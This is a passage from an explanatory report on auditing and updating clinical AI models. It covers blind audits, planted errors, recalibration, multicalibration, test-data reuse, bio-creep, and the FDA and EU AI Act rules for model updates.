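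In one set of simulations, weighting worked only when it included the information hidden from the model. Without that information, developers may have to accept a range instead of a single figure for the model's performance, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does for some measures.

Hospitals often have less information than these methods need. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Comparing a model's output with radiologists' reports was a fairly common way to evaluate it. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* did this for 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546. A chest radiologist reviewed those and agreed with the original report in all but two. This comparison could not reveal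 nodules that both the AI and the report had missed.

### How to run a blind audit

A blind audit measures the errors that are missing from the log. Sporring recommends checking randomly chosen unmarked outputs against an independent reference, and recording each one's chance of selection. In practice, the developer would:

1. Draw a random sample from all the outputs that experts left unmarked, including confident ones and any that nobody opened. Add some that experts changed, to find right answers they spoiled.
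2. Remove the model's prediction and the reviewer's decision, and give the auditor only the original case.
3. Have the auditor label each case from scratch.
4. Compare the auditor's labels with the delivered outputs, using a definition of "error" fixed in advance. For outlines, this might be a Dice score below 0.9.
5. Send disagreements to a panel, along with a random sample of agreements, so that the panel can also find shared mistakes.

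An audit of 300 unmarked outputs is enough to distinguish the two explanations at the start of this section. Under both, 9,550 of 10,000 outputs are unmarked. If the model has improved, 50 of those are wrong, and the audited sample should contain one or two errors. If the reviewer is catching fewer errors, 550 are wrong, and the sample should contain about 17.

Seventeen errors in 300 cases is a rate of 5.7%, or about 540 errors in all the unmarked outputs. The experts corrected 450, so the detection rate is 450 ÷ (450 + 540), or about 45%. With only 300 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 35% to 57%.

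If the audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

where *n* is the number of cases audited. For 300 cases, *p* is about 1%. A useful shortcut is 3 ÷ *n*. This is reassuring about the average, but 1% of 9,550 outputs is still about 95 errors.

A random sample of 300 cases provides much weaker evidence about small groups. If a group makes up 2% of patients, the sample contains about six of them, and even if none of the six has an error, the upper limit on the group's error rate is 39%. A developer who wants a limit of 1% in each of five groups needs to audit 300 cases from each, or 1,500 in total, and report the results separately. The weighting formula above then gives the overall rate.

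Such audits can take a long time. The physician in the RootPainter3D experiment took about seven minutes to outline a heart by hand, so auditing 300 hearts would take about 35 hours. Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare errors. In an example from Attenberg and colleagues, 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and a classifier is 95% accurate. An auditor would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless. People paid to hunt for errors find them faster, but a random sample is still needed to estimate how common the errors are.

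### How to use planted errors

Planting known errors among the predictions directly measures how often reviewers catch them. Including some predictions known to be right also measures how often reviewers wrongly change correct ones.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 60%. If their correction rate is 4.5% and they mark only real errors, the model's estimated error rate is 4.5% ÷ 0.6, or 7.5%. Because only 50 errors were planted, the true rate could be between about 6% and 10%.

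Planting errors to measure how many reviewers catch works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If they are easier, the estimated detection rate will be too high and the estimated error rate too low. Real errors from earlier blind audits are a good source because reviewers have already missed them once, but using only these would make detection look worse than it is. A mixture of error types, sizes and patient groups is better, with results reported separately for each. Planting too many errors could make reviewers more careful than usual. The developer should keep a list of the planted errors so that they can all be removed from the outputs afterwards.

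Nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of, so good results on planted errors don't rule out an unknown blind spot.

### When the auditor shares the blind spot

An audit measures how often the auditor disagrees with the delivered output. If 5.8% of unmarked outputs are wrong but the auditor would make all the same mistakes, auditing 300 cases will reveal no errors and give an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. Auditing 3,000 cases would lower that limit to 0.1%, even further below the true rate.

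It helps to choose an auditor who is likely to make different mistakes, such as an expert who trained elsewhere. A second AI model may be a poor choice. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect synthetic images in legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

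Prompting doesn't reliably stop a model from sharing human errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that asked models to correct for human errors or argue against the human view in forecasting tasks. Human and model errors remained positively correlated in 11 of 12 combinations of prompt and task. An AI auditor also needs to work without seeing the expert's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first.

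Proving that two reviewers' errors are unrelated takes a very large sample. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it shares more than 1.2 times as many errors with clinicians as chance would produce. At the error rates in their example, a pair with unrelated errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. If the result is inconclusive, they suggest that the hospital check more cases or restrict the model's use.

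Biopsies and later diagnoses can expose mistakes that every reviewer made, because they use information that was not in the original image. But they take time, and they are also selective labels. A patient whose cancer everyone missed may not have another test for years. Where treatment decisions have made an outcome impossible to observe, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would probably have happened. It treats these judgments as imperfect and evaluates those patients separately from patients with known outcomes. Any blind spot the experts share would affect their judgments too.

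## What are the limits of repeated recalibration?

A model can rank cases well and still state the wrong probabilities. Developers can often fix this by recalibration, which leaves the model alone and adjusts the probabilities it gives. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe it as the simplest kind of update to a clinical model. It takes three steps:

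1. Collect predictions that have labels. In a correction loop, these are the labels that experts have reviewed.
2. Fit a map from the stated probabilities to the frequencies in the labels. If the model gives 80% to 500 cases and 350 of them turn out positive, the map should turn 80% into about 70%.
3. Apply the map to each new prediction.

One common map is linear in log-odds:

ln(*f*(*p*) ÷ (1 − *f*(*p*))) = α × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + β

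Here *p* is the stated probability, *f*(*p*) is the recalibrated probability, and *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. A program chooses α and β to fit the labels. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated 90% becomes 75% and a stated 10% becomes 25%, which suits an overconfident model. With α = 1 and β = 0.69, all the odds double, so 50% becomes 67%.

For a yes-or-no question, this map is strictly increasing as long as α is above 0, so recalibration doesn't change how cases rank by score, and AUROC stays the same. If a model gives 70% to both a scar and a tumour, the map can lower both to 50% but can't separate them. To separate them, the developer has to retrain the model or give it more information.

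Recalibration can still change decisions. If the threshold is 50%, a case that moves from 45% to 60% changes from a no to a yes.

### Recalibrating labels before training

Developers can also recalibrate people's judgments before they train a model on them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried this on the task of finding "blasts", which can be a sign of leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. People tend to miss more positives when positives are rare. In an earlier experiment they reanalysed, students missed 51% of blasts when only one image in ten showed one. Majority votes missed even more, because the average student was more likely to be wrong than right about a blast.

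The new experiment had 290 participants on a crowdsourcing platform that runs labelling contests. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. To give participants feedback, the platform mixed in images with known answers, and either 20% or 50% of those showed blasts. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability. The researchers recalibrated the probabilities in two stages. First, they fitted a map for each person, using that person's answers on the known images. Then they averaged nine people's recalibrated probabilities for each image and fitted another map to the averages. The table shows the results when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts.

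| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, before recalibration | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, after recalibration | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine yes-or-no answers combined | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine recalibrated probabilities averaged | about 55% | below 3% |
| The same averages, recalibrated again | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibrating individuals' estimates made them miss more blasts, and averaging the estimates hardly helped. Epping and colleagues suggest that one person's recalibration map can be unstable because it is based on few images with known labels. Averaging also fails to add up independent evidence. Suppose two people independently put an image at 40% when blasts make up 20% of images. Each person's evidence raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.67. Together, their evidence would raise the odds to about 1.8, or 64%, but the average is still 40%. The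 crowd's averages were in fact too low, since about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed blasts. The second recalibration moved many of these averages above 50%, which reduced misses without changing the ranking of the images.

Neural networks trained on the various labels made similar errors, and those trained on the twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts. However, every network was less well calibrated than its training labels, so developers need to check the probabilities again after training. Using blasts for half of the feedback images also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

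### Combining a person's label with a model's probabilities

In 2021, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, used Bayes' rule to combine one person's label with a model's probabilities:

P(*j* | person says *i*, model) = φᵢⱼ*m*ⱼ ÷ Σₖ φᵢₖ*m*ₖ

Here *m*ⱼ is the model's recalibrated probability for class *j*, and φᵢⱼ is how often the person says *i* when the truth is *j*. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of a tumour and a doctor says "tumour". If the doctor says this for 90% of patients with tumours and 20% of healthy patients, the combined probability of a tumour is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%.

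| Photographs | Person's errors | Model's errors | Combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, distorted with noise | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

As few as ten cases with known answers were enough to fit the method. For one model, ten cases reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and 5,000 cases did no better. The method had only one adjustable number, so more data couldn't improve it much.

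The researchers also varied the model's confidence without changing its answers. Decisions that combined the model's and the person's judgments were about as accurate as the model alone when the model was overconfident, and about as accurate as the person alone when it was underconfident. Calibration therefore affects the accuracy of combined decisions, even though it doesn't change how the model ranks cases.

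The formula assumes that, for a given true answer, the person's label and the model's output are unrelated. This was roughly true of the crowd workers, who labelled the photographs independently of the model. It isn't true when an expert corrects a displayed prediction, because anchoring pulls the expert's answer towards the model's. The formula then counts the same evidence twice. A hospital using this method should record the expert's answer before showing them the prediction.

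### Which cases did the experts review?

A map fitted on reviewed cases may not suit the others. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 80%, and 800 are right, so it is already calibrated. Experts review the 200 that look most doubtful:

| | Answers | Right | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Not reviewed | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

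A recalibration map fitted on the reviewed answers would lower 80% to 60% and make a calibrated model underconfident. The developer can avoid this by fitting the map on a random sample or, if each case's chance of review is known, by using the weighting described in the previous section.

Some mismatches are easier to fix. Suppose half of the reviewed patients are ill but only 20% of all patients are, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The recalibrated odds of illness are four times too high for the full population, so a recalibrated probability of 80% should be 50%. Lowering β by 1.39 corrects every probability. This doesn't work if experts chose the cases for reasons that also affect the model's accuracy on them.

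### Calibrated to the expert

Recalibration makes the probabilities match the labels, including any errors in them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 scans an 80% chance of showing a tumour, and 700 of them do. The expert corrects 120 of the 300 false positives and leaves the other 180. That leaves 880 scans labelled as tumours, so recalibration raises 80% to 88%, although the true figure is 70%. The new probabilities would appear perfectly calibrated when checked against the same labels. If the higher figure makes experts more willing to accept the model's predictions, the next round will raise it again.

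More corrections of the same kind don't solve this, so the map needs labels from a blind audit or later test results. In their review of clinical AI, Feng and colleagues describe an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. Because diagnosing delirium is partly a matter of judgment, the people who assessed patients for the update were kept from knowing the model's predictions. A steady supply of independent labels also limits how much retraining can amplify a bias, as an earlier section explained.

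### Average calibration can hide opposite errors

Suppose a model gives its predictions an 80% probability of being right for two equally sized groups of patients. It is right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, so it is right 80% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. The recalibration map can't correct the errors within each group because both groups have the same stated probability.

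The developer could fit a separate map for each group. But patients belong to many overlapping groups, such as women, people over 70 and patients from one clinic, and maps that are right for women and for people over 70 may still be wrong for women over 70. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, sets a stricter requirement. For every group *g* in a chosen collection and every stated probability *v*,

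|observed frequency among cases in *g* given *v* − *v*| ≤ tolerance

A simple program can achieve this on the data it has:

1. Divide the predictions into narrow bands of probability.
2. Look for a group and a band where the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions for those cases by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group and band remain.

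The process has to stop because each shift lowers the average squared error. In the example, moving the groups to 90% and 70% lowers it from 0.16 to 0.15. Unlike a single map, these shifts can also improve the ranking, because they give different probabilities to patients who previously had the same one.

Multicalibration is only a partial answer because it covers only the groups that the developer lists, and the records have to show who belongs to them. It also needs enough labelled cases from each group. If a group makes up 2% of patients, 1,000 labelled cases would include about 20 from that group, an average of two in each of ten probability bands. And if experts miss the same errors in one group, multicalibration will fit that group's probabilities to the wrong labels.

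### Recalibrating after every case

A developer can update the map each time a new label arrives. Frequent updates adapt quickly when patients or treatments change, but they also respond to chance. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, limited this risk by comparing the updated model with the original one:

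average extra loss = (1 ÷ *T*) Σₜ [loss of updated model on case *t* − loss of original model on case *t*]

The researchers' method starts with a map and a measure of how uncertain it is, and adjusts both after each case. The map changes more slowly when the initial uncertainty is lower, so the developer can choose a starting level that guarantees a limit on the extra loss. The researchers mostly set this limit at 5% of the original model's initial loss. The guarantee holds however the data change, as long as the method can always return to the original model.

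In simulations, two versions of the method reduced an index of calibration error from 0.83 to 0.27 and 0.24, where 0 is ideal. The researchers also tested both versions on about 108,000 hospital admissions, predicting which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The original model had an average AUROC of 0.904. Combining it with a second model retrained every 270 admissions raised this to about 0.925.

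The guarantee applies to the average loss over the whole period. Feng and colleagues point out in the later review that an updated model can beat the original on average and still do worse in some groups or at some times. The loss is also calculated from the recorded labels, so the guarantee doesn't protect against errors that experts left in them.

### Choosing each version on the same test set

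Reliable test labels are expensive, so developers are tempted to use the same test set for every update. They may choose a version that just happens to suit those cases. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test, a developer who tries ten unrelated ones has about a 40% chance of approving at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploits lucky test results. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes and tested each on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, but after each pass made another in the same direction. With a 10% error rate allowed for each test, the developer approved at least one inferior version in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests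 indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by an average of 0.025.

An error budget limits the chance of approving any bad change in the whole series, for example to 10%. The simplest method divides this budget equally among all the tests that might take place. The tests soon become very strict, because each new proposal can depend on which earlier ones passed, and this multiplies the number of possible tests. With 15 rounds, the budget is split among 32,767 of them (2¹⁵ − 1).

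Feng and colleagues found ways to use the budget more efficiently. When a change passes, its share of the budget goes to later tests, and the calculation allows for the similarity between successive versions. Their most effective method also requires the developer to write down an update plan in advance. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly helpful updates, equal division approved two updates on average and ended with an AUROC of 0.75, while the most effective method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. In the first simulation, all the budgets kept the chance of approving an inferior version to about 10%.

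### Bio-creep

Small losses in accuracy can add up even if every test uses new data. Suppose a model is 90% accurate and the rule allows each update to lower accuracy by up to one percentage point. After ten updates the model could be 80% accurate, although every update followed the rule. Small losses are also hard to detect, because with 400 test cases the margin of error around an accuracy of 90% is about three points.

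Researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it with several approval rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A new version could be up to five points worse in sensitivity or specificity if it was better in the other. In one simulation, the proposed versions slowly got worse. In another, they improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version.

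| A new version has to pass a comparison with | Slow decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each version only with the last approved one allowed a slow decline. Comparing only with the original prevented that decline but let a model that had first improved lose much of its gain. Comparing with every approved version worked in both cases. Developers should therefore keep the original model and all approved versions so they can run them on new test cases.

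This protection slows down good updates. In a simulation where every proposed version was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 with the strict rule and 0.790 when every update was approved. Feng and colleagues also found that the rule can't protect indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

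An error budget also controls errors only if the data keep the same distribution over the whole period, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains. In the bio-creep study, when the better of two versions changed over time, the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model. These results all come from simulations, so they don't show how often bio-creep happens in hospitals.

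New test data need independent labels, because labels made by correcting the current version's predictions would favour that version over a new one. Developers should also check results for each patient group and count the predictions that the current version gets right but the new one gets wrong.

### Rules for updating medical AI and other high-risk systems

Few developers of clinical AI have published plans for updating their models. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 390 studies from 2020 and 2021 and found that only 9% mentioned an update plan, though almost all the models were still at the research stage.

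In the United States, Congress created a route for planned changes in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended. Guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 recommends three parts:

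- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the manufacturer will manage data and retrain the model;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Section 515C also guards against one form of bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any planned changes. But the section sets no limit on how much accuracy a device may lose over a series of its own updates, so the manufacturer's protocol needs to include one.

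Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must design these systems to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any such loops. This clearly covers a model that trains itself on its own uncorrected predictions. It is less clear whether it covers a model that stays locked between releases while its developer retrains it on experts' corrections. Article 43 resembles the US approach in that changes the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't require a new assessment.

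These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, which in the 2024 Act include grading students' work | 2 December 2027 |
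| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, which in the 2024 Act include those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.
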